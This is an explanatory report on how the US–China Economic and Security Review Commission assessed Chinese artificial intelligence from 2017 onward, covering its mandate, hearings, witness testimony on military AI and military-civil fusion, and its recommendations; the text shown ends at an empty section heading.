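# How the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission Has Assessed Chinese AI, 2017 to 2026

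## What the commission is and how it reaches its findings

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body in the US legislative branch. Each year it reports to Congress on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and makes recommendations that Congress may take up or ignore. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its twelve members.

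In 2017 the commission wrote about Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) as one item in a critique of Beijing's industrial policy. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a full chapter on China and the "AI stack", the layers of equipment, chips, software and models that AI systems depend on.

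### Mandate, members and powers

Congress created the commission on October 30, 2000, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001. Mike Kuiken, now its vice chair, explained the timing in an interview, *The China Commission's Report*. Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and "permanent normal trade relations", which would give Chinese goods ordinary US tariff rates without a yearly renewal. It approved both but wanted a body to monitor both China and the executive branch afterwards. The commission inherited staff, materials and offices from an earlier Trade Deficit Review Commission, whose members stayed on until congressional leaders made new appointments. It was originally called the US–China Security Review Commission, and Congress added "Economic and" to the name in 2003.

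The law, which USCC's *Charter* reproduces, lists eleven subjects that every annual report must discuss. AI is not one of them, and Congress last rewrote the list in 2014. The commission covers AI under other subjects on the list: the transfer of advanced technology and research to China, the adequacy of US export control laws, investment between the two countries, Chinese military modernization and cyber operations. Congress asked the commission to assess the security consequences of the US–China economic relationship rather than AI in general, and the commission chooses its questions accordingly.

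The majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House each appoint three commissioners, according to USCC's *Fact Sheet*. Each party's leaders therefore pick six, whichever party controls Congress, and neither party's appointees can form a majority alone. Appointees must have expertise in national security and US–China relations. They serve terms of about two years, can be reappointed, and have one vote each. They elect a chair and vice chair from among themselves.

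The commission can hold hearings, administer oaths and request information directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and any other federal agency. Rules protecting sources and methods apply to any intelligence it receives, and all commissioners must hold security clearances. The statute does not empower the commission to subpoena witnesses, issue regulations or force a vote in Congress. Since 2005 it has also been subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on openness in federal advisory bodies.

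### The 2025 reporting cycle

A cycle is built around public hearings, usually six a year, each with one Republican and one Democratic co-chair. Commissioners held six in 2025 and heard 50 witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks, according to the letter that opens USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Their subjects were:

- Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year manufacturing plan
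- China's relations with Russia, Iran and North Korea
- Southeast Asia and the Pacific Islands
- space
- energy
- supply chain chokepoints

None of the six hearings had AI in its title, so the AI material in the 2025 report must have come from hearings on broader subjects, or from briefings and staff research.

The commission announces each hearing in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. A typical notice, for a hearing on India in early 2026, names the two co-chairs, Hal Brands and Jonathan Stivers, invites written statements from any interested party by a set date, and reserves time for commissioners to question the witnesses. The commission later posts a transcript.

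The commission also gathers evidence outside its hearings. In 2025 commissioners received classified and unclassified briefings from executive agencies, the military, the intelligence community, foreign officials and private experts. In July 2026 a delegation went to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where it met Chinese officials, think tanks and companies and discussed AI among other subjects. ChinaTechNews' *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026) quotes Kuiken's pledge to return at least once a year. The commission hires outside authors to write about some subjects. The consultant Michael Schiffer wrote its report on the Dalai Lama's succession, released in August 2026.

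USCC's 2020 page *Commission Staff* lists eighteen full-time professionals under an executive director, who runs the hearing cycle and oversees the development of the annual report. The staff specialize in trade, economics, weapons proliferation and foreign policy, and some read Chinese. A small group of analysts therefore covers subjects from undersea warfare to commodity markets, and AI is one of many.

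The 2025 text was current as of October 10. All twelve commissioners voted to approve it, and the commission sent it to Congress on November 18, ahead of the legal deadline of December 1. The text was by then more than five weeks old, which matters more for a comparison of AI models than for a chapter on the Pacific Islands. In an *Opening Statement* at the release, the chair, Reva Price (2025), presented the unanimous vote as a sign of the commissioners' commitment to a bipartisan approach. The vote does show that appointees of both parties could agree on the same wording, but it is not a separate check on the evidence, because the commissioners who voted also held the hearings and supervised the drafting.

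The German Marshall Fund's *Inside the 2025 US-China Economic and Security Commission Report* counts 28 recommendations in the 2025 report. Each year the commission marks ten as the most important. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that one of the ten for 2025 is in the classified annex and concerns competition in advanced technologies, including AI. The public list of the commission's AI recommendations for that year is therefore incomplete. The 2026 report has 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

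### Who stands behind which document

The commission's website holds several kinds of text under one logo. They differ in who answers for the wording.

| Text | Who answers for it | What it commits the commission to |
|---|---|---|
| Witness testimony | The witness | Nothing; the commission chose to hear the witness |
| Staff paper or contracted research | The staff member or consultant | Nothing; the commission requested the work and posted it |
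| Chapter text in an annual report | The commission, by vote | An account of the evidence, with sources in the notes |
| Key finding | The commission, by vote | A summary judgment at the head of a chapter |
| Recommendation | The commission, by vote | A proposal for Congress or the president, binding on neither |

The mistake journalists make most often is to attribute staff papers to the commission. In March 2026 the commission posted *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on Chinese AI by Ngor Luong, one of its senior policy analysts. The News, a Pakistani outlet, then quoted two sentences from the paper and reported that the commission "wrote" them. The paper ends with a disclaimer that its release does not necessarily imply endorsement by the commission, any commissioner or other staff. USCC's *Research Archive* has a similar notice for all the research it holds.

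The mistake is easy to make because Luong's paper opens with a list headed "Key Findings", the label that the annual reports use for judgments on which commissioners have voted, and closes with steps that "Congress could consider", which look much like recommendations. The commission's own staff are also inconsistent. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published a month before the 2026 annual report, cites what is evidently the same paper as a "USCC staff paper" in one entry and a "USCC report" in another.

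The vote covers the whole annual report, but the key findings give less detail than the chapters. A chapter has room for figures, dates, conflicting estimates and the names of witnesses, which a key finding condenses into a sentence or two without notes. For example, a chapter may cite an estimate from a hearing and name the witness who gave it, while the finding at the top may repeat the substance without the name. Checking how well a key finding is supported therefore requires reading the chapter, and often the hearing transcript.

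The commission's recommendations add a judgment about policy to its findings, so a reader could accept every finding on Chinese chips and still think the proposed remedy is too costly or addresses the wrong problem.

### How it differs from an intelligence agency and from the House Select Committee

The commission differs from an intelligence agency, which collects secret information, serves the executive branch first and by convention leaves policy advice to others. The commission collects no intelligence, depends on what agencies agree to share, works largely in public and is legally required to give advice. Some of what commissioners learn in classified briefings appears in the public report, according to the USCC letter of 2025, and the rest goes into the annex. Outside readers cannot check the statements that came from a briefing.

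News stories also confuse the commission with the House Select Committee on China, whose members are sitting representatives. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the committee, and its Democratic members keep a separate website. On November 20, 2026, two days after the commission's annual report came out, the committee announced a study of Chinese AI models in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). It worked on the study with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The study resembles the commission's work in having findings, recommendations and a classified annex. But its foreword comes from the two committee chairmen, who, unlike the commissioners, can introduce bills and vote on them. Each party chooses half of the commissioners.

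### The terms the commission uses

Industrial policy is the use of government money, regulation and purchasing to support chosen industries. In 2015, for example, Beijing launched Made in China 2025 to raise domestic capability and market share in ten high-value manufacturing sectors.

US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, repeats this definition. The commission's staff divide the AI stack into infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure depends on a long supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC use these machines to make chips designed by other companies, such as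 Nvidia. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, is so large that a silicon wafer 300 millimeters across yields fewer than 80, compared with thousands of ordinary microchips. Manufacturers package such chips beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid delaying their calculations. Thousands of the finished units then go into a data center, where software such as Nvidia's CUDA lets them share a calculation.

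Models run on this equipment, and applications such as chatbots or factory control systems run on the models. A shortage in a lower layer limits what engineers can do in the layers above it. Governments may also treat the layers differently. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, semiconductors get the most state support in China, while large technology companies are in charge of software frameworks.

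Compute is the processing power available for AI. Developers use it to train models and to run them. During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions as the model processes large amounts of text, images or other data. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. According to GeekWire's glossary of AI terms, a training run lasts months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while one answer costs a fraction of a cent, but users request billions a day. The glossary also cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that inference accounted for a third of AI compute in 2023 and about two-thirds in 2026. A chip shortage may therefore limit a country's ability to build models, serve them to users, or both.

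A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are called weights. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed, and customers can use it only through the developer's website or software interface. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it, within the terms of the license, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open source in the strict sense also includes the code and training data. Writers often use "open" for both, and Luong notes that most of the "open" models in *Two Loops* are only open-weight.

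Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale abroad of items such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington has tightened the limits on AI chips for China in several rounds since 2022, although in December 2025 it approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, as The News recounted. To decide which chips are too powerful, regulators use a measure called total processing performance:

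total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000. Dividing the score by the chip's area gives its performance density. Controls on shipments alone do not stop a foreign customer from renting the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

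Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the least settled of these terms. It generally means a system that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive tasks. The commission's 2024 report, as Luong restates it, defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system equal to a competent professional in every field would meet the first part of that definition but not the second. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but Luong explains that in Chinese documents it refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate such systems with human intelligence.

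## 2017 and 2018: AI as a target of Chinese industrial policy

In 2017 the commission described AI as "machine programs that can teach themselves" and may eventually mimic human thought. It assessed Chinese AI in *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*, one of two sections on high technology in its *2017 Annual Report*, dated November 15. The section devotes about two and a half of its 33 pages, excluding endnotes, to AI. The other high technology section covers advanced weapons.

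Much of the evidence came from a public hearing on March 16, 2017. The agenda of USCC's *Hearing on "China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech"* (2017) lists nine witnesses on three panels:

- computing: Addison Snell of Intersect360 Research, Mark Brinda of Bain and John Costello of Flashpoint
- industrial and military robotics: Henrik Christensen of the University of California, San Diego, Jonathan Ray of the contractor Defense Group and Patrick Sinko of Rutgers University
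- biotechnology: Ben Shobert of Rubicon Strategy Group, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Edward You of the FBI

No panel at the hearing recorded in *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017) dealt with AI. The commission sent the record to Congress on April 12, three months before Beijing published its national AI plan, so the witnesses could not comment on the plan.

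### How Beijing builds up an industry

The commission described a sequence of decisions. The State Council, China's cabinet, selects industries that it considers important and issues a national plan for each. Ministries and local governments then write more detailed plans with their own targets, and use money, regulation and purchasing to meet them. Commission staff illustrated the tools with examples from industries other than AI:

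- Localization targets. Planners wanted the state aircraft maker COMAC to raise its share of the domestic wide-body market from 5 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2025.
- Subsidies. At least 21 cities and five provinces had pledged a combined $6 billion for robotics.
- Research funding. Government spending on research and development grew more than 350 percent between 2005 and 2015, to $44.5 billion.
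- Procurement. In 2012 Beijing ordered central agencies to buy only Chinese car brands.
- Technical standards. The central bank announced an encryption standard for bank cards that only the state-owned UnionPay used, so Visa and MasterCard had to pay to redesign theirs.
- Investment rules. Officials "encouraged" foreign investment in car making until 2010, "permitted" it until 2014 and "restricted" it in 2015, by which time domestic firms could compete.
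- Recruitment. The Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008, had brought more than 4,000 foreigners to Chinese laboratories, companies and research centers.

The commission also cited industrial espionage and the purchase of foreign companies. In August 2016, for example, the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, a leading German maker of industrial robots.

Solar power was the commission's main example of the results of Chinese industrial policy. China's Finance Ministry paid 50 to 60 percent of the production costs of selected companies, and state banks allocated about $41 billion to the industry in less than two years. By 2016 China made 71 percent of the world's solar modules. Production had quickly outgrown domestic demand, and exports contributed to an 80 percent fall in world prices between 2008 and 2013. The commission counted 86 bankruptcies and closures from 2009 to 2015,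 mostly among American and European competitors. It also acknowledged that the policy had hurt China through wasted capital, excess capacity and weak incentives to innovate. Robotics already had similar problems. About 400 of China's 800 robot companies were founded in 2015 alone, and a Chinese vice minister complained of low quality and duplication.

The solar example is of limited use for AI, where the commission documented only a few of these tools. Local governments had pledged more than $7 billion, and cities such as Shenzhen were giving start-ups $1 million. In February 2017 Beijing's planning agency approved a national deep learning laboratory under the search company Baidu but did not disclose the funding. The commission compared the local pledges with the $1.1 billion that the US government invested in unclassified AI research in 2015. The comparison is poor because it sets pledges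 with no stated period against a single year of spending.

Most of the evidence on AI concerned what Chinese companies were doing in the United States. Baidu had two research centers in Silicon Valley, and Tencent had announced one in Seattle. Between 2010 and 2016 Chinese investors put money into at least 51 American AI companies, including Neurala, whose technology the US Air Force and NASA had used. Huawei gave the University of California, Berkeley $1 million for joint basic research, and Baidu worked with Nvidia on self-driving cars. Baidu had also hired the former Microsoft executive Qi Lu and the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng, although Ng left in March 2017.

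The commission acknowledged that this activity created jobs, funded start-ups and contributed to research. But it objected that American companies had no comparable freedom in China, and warned that technology shared with a commercial partner might reach the Chinese military under a policy of integrating civilian and military development. It did not document any such transfer involving AI.

### Made in China 2025 and the New Generation AI Development Plan

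The commission treated Made in China 2025 mainly as a threat to American sales. AI is not one of the plan's ten sectors, though next-generation information technology and robotics come closest. The commission relied on an October 2015 roadmap from the Chinese Academy of Engineering that set market-share targets for domestic producers. Two of the targets relate to AI. By 2025, Chinese brands were to have more than 60 percent of the Chinese market for smart manufacturing products and more than 50 percent for partially autonomous cars. The commission warned that meeting these targets would close a growing market to American and other foreign companies.

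The commission also added up eight state funds and credit lines announced since 2014 for strategic sectors, which totaled $250.7 billion. The largest, at $107.5 billion, was for integrated circuits, and none was specifically for AI. The total is of announced amounts, which may differ from what the funds eventually spent.

The State Council released the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, four months before the commission's annual report came out. The commission summarized the plan in one sentence of the main text, reporting that China aimed to match international AI technology by 2020 and to be at the forefront by 2030, with a domestic market worth $147.7 billion. It also mentioned the plan in an appendix on autonomous systems, but did not discuss how ministries would carry it out or whether the dates were realistic. The commission presented the plan as one of a series of state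 initiatives, following the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, which had already called for commercial use of AI in all sectors.

### The ranking of the two countries

The commission sorted nine technologies by which country led. It said it had considered the number of firms, market share, research funding, patent applications, and journal articles and their citations. The table gives its conclusions and the main evidence for each.

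| Technology | Verdict | Evidence in the 2017 section |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Close competition | US ahead in patent applications, firms and funding; Baidu ahead in synthetic speech |
| Quantum information science | Close competition | 918 US patent applications to China's 522; US research spending of $419.1 million to $256.1 million |
| High-performance computing | Close competition | 168 of the world's top 500 supercomputers in the US, 160 in China; the two fastest in China |
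| Exascale computing | China leads | First machine expected in 2020 in China, 2021 in the US |
| Commercial drones | China leads | The Chinese company DJI had about 70 percent of the world industry in 2015 |
| Cloud computing | US leads | US firms were at least four of the top five in each market in 2016 |
| Collaborative robots | US leads | A technological lead, without figures |
| Nanotechnology | US leads | 22,067 US articles in leading journals from 2003 to 2013, 3,421 Chinese |
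| Biotechnology | US leads | Nearly 37 percent of articles in top journals in 2015, against 1.4 percent |

The commission's key finding on AI was that China, "led by Baidu", was "now on par with the United States". This was stronger than the evidence in the text. The commission reported that the United States led in patent applications, number of AI firms and funding, though China was closing the gap quickly. It also cited Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google's business in China, who said American companies were two years ahead in driverless cars. Lee said the most advanced research still took place in the United States, while Chinese researchers dominated mid-level work.

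The evidence of a Chinese lead was in speech technology. Baidu's DeepVoice converted text into a nearly human voice more than 400 times faster than the system from Google's DeepMind. The result was impressive, but it measured speed on one task and cannot establish parity across AI as a whole. The comparison relied on articles in *The Economist*, *Wired*, *Forbes Asia*, *Inverse* and *The New York Times* rather than on testimony. The ranking's label, "close competition", fits this evidence better than "on par".

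Quantum technology shows a similar discrepancy. The key finding was that China had "closed the technological gap", but Costello, the witness on the subject, had told the commission that the United States remained at the forefront, although its lead had "slipped considerably". American applicants led in quantum computing patent applications by 295 to 29, while Chinese applicants led in quantum cryptography by 367 to 233.

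The evidence on computing was stronger. China's fastest supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, 5.3 times as fast as the best American machine. Its processors were designed and made entirely in China. American vendors' share of the top 500 machines had fallen from 83.2 percent in 2014 to 48.4 percent in 2017. But owners enter the list voluntarily, and the commission noted that China's rise was partly due to more Chinese owners taking part. Exascale machines, which perform a billion billion calculations a second, did not yet exist, so the verdict on them was based on the two governments' schedules.

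The commission also discussed export controls on computing. In February 2015 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export supercomputer parts to four Chinese institutions, after the National University of Defense Technology had used American components to simulate nuclear explosions. The commission reported that the controls had prevented China from upgrading its Tianhe-2 and would cause problems for at least 154 other supercomputers with Intel components. But the controls could also strengthen the case for Chinese chips. Snell testified that the United States was losing its ability to restrain other countries in this way, partly because Beijing funded domestic alternatives so consistently.

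On robotics, the commission drew on a study it had commissioned from Defense Group in 2016. Ray (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described rapid growth in commercial and military robotics. The Defense Group study found shortages of talent and high-quality precision parts. Foreign companies supplied 69 percent of the robots installed in China in 2016. China had 49 robots per 10,000 workers in 2015, compared with 176 in the United States and 531 in South Korea.

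### Elsa Kania on AI and unmanned weapons

The commission had already heard testimony on military AI on February 23, three weeks before the March hearing. The third panel of its *Hearing on China's Advanced Weapons* (2017) covered counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons. The panelists were Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group; Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies; and Kevin Pollpeter of the research organization CNA.

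*Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017) began with an inventory of the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) drones. Most were small tactical aircraft for reconnaissance, communications relay and electronic warfare. The air force also had the GJ-1, an armed drone roughly comparable to the American Predator. Chinese engines, data links and airborne electronics reportedly lagged behind American ones.

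She thought the PLA might have reason to pursue autonomy faster than the United States because it knew well how vulnerable a drone's satellite link is. Satellite control had extended the CH-4's range from 250 kilometers to as much as 1,000, but an enemy can jam or hack the link. Chinese researchers had studied how to jam American drones, so the PLA might prefer aircraft that could operate without a link.

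On AI, Kania explained that PLA strategists expected to move from "informatized" warfare, which depends on digital networks, to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI supports or performs tasks on the battlefield. She described three lines of work:

- Swarms. In November 2016 the state-owned company CETC and Tsinghua University revealed a formation of nearly 70 small drones flying autonomously. Large numbers of cheap drones might overwhelm the defenses of an aircraft carrier.
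- Missiles. A designer at the state missile maker CASIC said that future cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI, and that commanders could give them new tasks in flight.
- Command. After Google's AlphaGo defeated a champion at Go, the PLA's Joint Staff Department pointed to the match as proof of AI's potential in operational command. A team at the National University of Defense Technology had worked on command software since 2006 and reportedly delivered a system to units by December 2015.

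Kania was cautious about what this evidence proved. She relied on open Chinese sources of uncertain reliability, could not verify the missile claims, and had no detailed account of what the command software did. She judged that the intelligence of the unmanned systems was probably still "relatively limited". Overall, she concluded that China had the capability to keep pace with the United States in AI "or perhaps even overtake" it. This was a judgment about potential, unlike the key finding nine months later. She added in a note that China appeared to publish more AI research than the United States but that the quality was difficult to compare.

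She also told commissioners that the Ministry of Science and Technology had reportedly asked experts to draft an AI plan running to 2030. The State Council released such a plan five months after her testimony.

In its section on computing and robotics, the commission used Kania's work without citing her testimony. For her point that AI's commercial uses make military transfers hard to control, it cited *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, which she published in The National Interest two days before the hearing. Parts of the article closely match her testimony. For military-civil integration, the commission cited her article on the July plan. It did not include her warnings about unverifiable claims with either citation. The commission covered military robotics in the neighboring section on advanced weapons, which separated the commercial assessment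 of AI from most of the military evidence.

### The recommendations of 2017

The commission attached two recommendations to the section on computing, robotics and biotechnology. Both cover advanced technology in general, including AI.

The Commission first asked Congress to have the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, identify where the United States was falling behind China in funding, workforce training and coordination between agencies. The council would then write a strategic plan and update it every two years. The Commission was concerned that the United States could gradually lose its technological lead because its efforts were inconsistent, a problem Costello had described in quantum research and Snell in supercomputing.

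The commission also wanted the FBI and the Commerce Department to expand their outreach to academics, companies, venture capitalists and start-ups. The agencies would explain the risks of Chinese investors and partners, describe recruitment programs such as Thousand Talents, and teach how to prevent espionage. The commission aimed to stop American technology from reaching Chinese competitors or the PLA through deals whose risks the American side had not understood.

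Neither proposal would have blocked a transaction or restricted an export. Kania had gone somewhat further in February, when she suggested that Congress consider more oversight of Chinese investments and partnerships in AI, steady research funding, closer intelligence monitoring of PLA advances, and better defenses against drone swarms and jamming.

### Weapons and networks in 2018

On May 10, 2018, the commission posted *China's Advanced Weapons Systems* (2018), a study that consultants at Jane's had written under contract. It covered space weapons, unmanned systems, maneuverable reentry vehicles, directed energy, railguns and military uses of AI, largely the same subjects as the February 2017 hearing. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the study presented the weapons as part of a Chinese shift from "informatized" to "intelligentized" arms, the same transition that Kania had described.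 It reported that all of the programs were moving forward at "full speed", which is better evidence of the priority Beijing gave them than of how well the weapons performed.

The commission's 2018 annual report, published that November, examined fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and the Internet of Things, the everyday objects and machines that exchange data online. Both are connected to AI through data and autonomous machines. In 2017, the commission had called 5G critical for self-driving vehicles and listed AI among the technologies that depend on advanced computing.

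Two of the 2018 recommendations addressed these networks. One called for an annual report to Congress on how federal agencies were handling supply chain risks from China, to keep vulnerable equipment out of government systems. The other asked telecommunications regulators to identify the steps and any new legal powers needed for a fast and secure 5G rollout, because Chinese-made equipment could expose American networks to spying or disruption. Both recommendations would protect the infrastructure that carries data for AI but did not address AI development.

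## 2019: the first detailed assessment of Chinese AI

In 2017 the commission had heard about AI alongside supercomputers, robots and advanced weapons. On June 7, 2019, it gave the subject a panel of its own, at a hearing that also covered new materials and new energy. Commissioners Thea Lee and Robin Cleveland presided. USCC's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) lists three witnesses on AI:

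- Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student at Oxford who led China research at the university's Center for the Governance of AI and translated Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had spent most of 2018 in Beijing
- Elsa Kania, who had testified on military AI in 2017 and now worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank

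The three knew each other's work well. Kania was also a research fellow at CSET, Ding and Toner had written an article together on the idea of an AI arms race, and CSET described all three as its own in a summary of the hearing. They still disagreed about how far China had come. The commission published its annual report on November 14, including a section on the three fields the hearing had covered.

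### How military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian and military organizations. Cleveland called it a "whole of nation effort" to link commercial production, research institutions and military programs. She said it was meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, prepare the economy to mobilize quickly for war, and build strength in cyber and information warfare. She warned that American universities and companies could become "unwitting partners", because the Chinese military could freely use research done by civilians.

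Kania traced military-civil fusion to Mao Zedong's concept of people's war and to "civil-military integration" in the 2000s, when bureaucratic barriers kept most commercial companies out of defense work. Beijing began to treat fusion as a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 Xi Jinping took charge of a new central commission to carry it out. Most provinces and cities then started their own programs. Much of the money came through "guidance funds", which combine government money with private venture capital and direct it to industries that officials choose. One national fund, launched in September 2016, began with $4.4 billion.

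Yunzhou-Tech, a private company that makes unmanned boats, is one of Kania's examples. It developed the M80B, a small boat for surveying the seabed, with a naval mapping institute and a technology center of China's civilian ocean agency. In November 2017 the boat went to Antarctica with the research ship *Snow Dragon*, because ice and weather make surveys there dangerous for a crew. In June 2018 Yunzhou tested a "shark swarm" of drone boats. At the Zhuhai air show that year it displayed the Look Out II, an unmanned boat carrying four missiles with a range of up to 5 kilometers. The boat could reportedly navigate by itself, but a person still controlled the missiles.

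Kania thought the Chinese navy was likely to acquire some of Yunzhou's boats, though she did not report a purchase. The case still illustrates Cleveland's concern, because a foreign oceanographer who helped Yunzhou improve its survey boats would have had little say over where else the company used the results.

### Ding's case that China was not about to overtake the United States

In his testimony to the USCC, Ding rejected the popular picture of China as an "AI superpower". Air Force Times (2019) quoted this challenge first in its account of the hearing. Ding blamed what he called the "AI abstraction problem", in which people use "AI" for anything from branches of mathematics to drone swarms, which makes the term too vague for comparing countries. He therefore made separate comparisons of research inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry, and the fields within AI.

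| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed in other jurisdictions | 32% | 4% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, relative to the world average | 83% above | 15% below |
| Share of the world's AI practitioners | 26% | 13% |
| Share of the world's AI experts | 41% | 2% |
| Share of AI open-source software, by home of main developers | 66% | 13% |
| Share of world funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | 38% | 48% |
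| Facial recognition patents in 2017 | Fewer than 150 | 900 |
| Military patents on autonomous or unmanned systems, 2003 to 2015 | More than 700 | Fewer than 100 |

China led the world in the number of AI patents and papers, but Ding thought that these counts exaggerated its position. One econometric study had found that Chinese subsidies inflated patent numbers by more than 20 percent. Filing abroad costs money, so a patent filed in several countries is more likely to be valuable. Ding divided AI talent into practitioners, who can apply existing AI software to a problem, and experts, who do fundamental research. China ranked second in practitioners but was far behind in experts. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had similarly ranked China second in total AI talent but sixth in top talent.

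Some of Ding's measures have the same faults as those he criticized. He objected that a House subcommittee had cited China's total research spending as evidence about AI. But his evidence of an American lead in corporate research was the total research budgets of software companies, where 12 of the top 20 were American and three were Chinese. After warning against raw patent counts, he relied on them for facial recognition and military autonomy. His count of military autonomy patents stopped in 2015, two years before Beijing's national AI plan. Under questioning, he acknowledged that many important weapons never appear in patents, although their components often do.

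These faults weaken individual comparisons more than the overall conclusion. The measures of quality were mostly consistent with each other, and the figures on open-source software came from a Chinese government white paper.

The witnesses offered less evidence on chips. Ding said that China's semiconductor fund had spent only a fraction of its planned $150 billion and had failed to produce advances at the frontier. He also quoted Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told Chinese legislators in November 2018 that American sanctions on the telecommunications company ZTE had exposed the danger of importing high-end chips and basic software. Kania agreed that China's efforts to catch up in semiconductors had met with limited success, but she considered the country's recent progress in AI chips more promising. Neither witness compared the performance of Chinese and American chips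 in written testimony.

### Talent, data and open research

Toner considered skilled people the main American advantage. Of the computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States, 59 percent were born abroad. More than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering intended to stay after graduating, and nearly as many were still there five and ten years later. She feared visa delays and tighter immigration rules would reverse this flow, which would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government". Her figures on students' plans ended in 2015, so they could not show whether the recent changes were already driving people away. Kania also saw an American lead in talent, but thought China's expansion of AI education could give it a major advantage in 10 or 20 years.

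The witnesses doubted the common claim that China's huge online population gives it a general advantage in AI. Toner explained that AI systems learn patterns from data about a particular problem. Shopping records, for example, help a company predict purchases but not build a self-driving car. Lax privacy rules in China would therefore mainly help Chinese companies sell to Chinese consumers. The United States was better placed for military purposes, because it had more bases and platforms collecting data with more sensors. Ding added that Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, had generated millions of miles of driving data by simulation, which could make a large population less of an advantage.

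Kania agreed that the value of data depends on its use, but she was more worried about data in medicine and genetics. Chinese health companies were collecting large amounts of biological data, and some had partnerships with American hospitals and universities. Commissioner Michael Wessel raised data theft, citing the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. All three witnesses agreed that the United States needed better cybersecurity.

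They were also asked how to stop Beijing from taking American technology without damaging the open research that produces it. Toner acknowledged the risk but thought AI differed from, say, a rocket fuel formula, which a visiting researcher could take home and use at once. AI researchers published most of their work anyway. Developers around the world, including in China, built AI with TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook, and their use of it strengthened the American companies. Broad restrictions would slow American laboratories and push researchers to Canada, Britain or China.

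She recommended limiting controls to technology that was essential to weapons, understood by only a few experts in friendly countries, and unavailable elsewhere. She said the vast majority of AI research met none of these conditions.

### Kania's evidence on military AI

Kania told the commission that in the coming years or decades the PLA "may offset and even surpass" the American military. Her written testimony, CNAS's *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has nearly 300 notes, many citing Chinese military newspapers and official statements. In October 2017 Xi had told the PLA to speed up the shift to "intelligentized" warfare that she had described in her 2017 testimony. The Academy of Military Science had since built up a technology institute with several hundred researchers and a center for AI. CETC had enlarged its drone swarms from 67 aircraft to 119 and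 then 200, and had a joint laboratory with Baidu to apply AI and cloud computing to military command systems.

Most of this is evidence of effort. A contest or a new laboratory shows what the PLA wants, but a demonstration may be meant to impress a rival. Kania made this point about reports of a classified program for AI-enabled submarines, which she thought China had deliberately let appear in English. She thought software to help a submarine's crew make decisions would be more feasible in the near term than a fully autonomous submarine.

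She also listed obstacles. The PLA had trouble recruiting technical specialists, and parts of its bureaucracy did not share their data. It did not appear to have fully revised its doctrine since 1999. It had no recent combat experience, so it might underestimate how often complex autonomous systems fail in battle. Political indoctrination took time away from training and could discourage initiative.

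Commissioner James Talent, a former senator, asked whether Kania and Ding were contradicting each other. Both said no. Ding had compared capabilities he could measure, while Kania had studied military plans and research that are harder to observe. Toner summed up the evidence by saying China was clearly paying attention to AI but had "not yet had significant success". Kania objected that results were beginning to appear, and mentioned hypersonic weapons and the PLA's use of machine learning to interpret satellite data. Hypersonic weapons are weak evidence of strength in AI, however, because much of the difficulty in building them lies in other areas of engineering.

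Another commissioner, Michael McDevitt, asked for an authoritative Chinese source for the goal of surpassing the United States. Kania cited remarks by Xi, statements by the general in charge of the PLA's science and technology commission, and a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. The textbook urges latecomer militaries to leap ahead of the leader, which Kania took to mean the United States.

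### Fusion on paper and in practice

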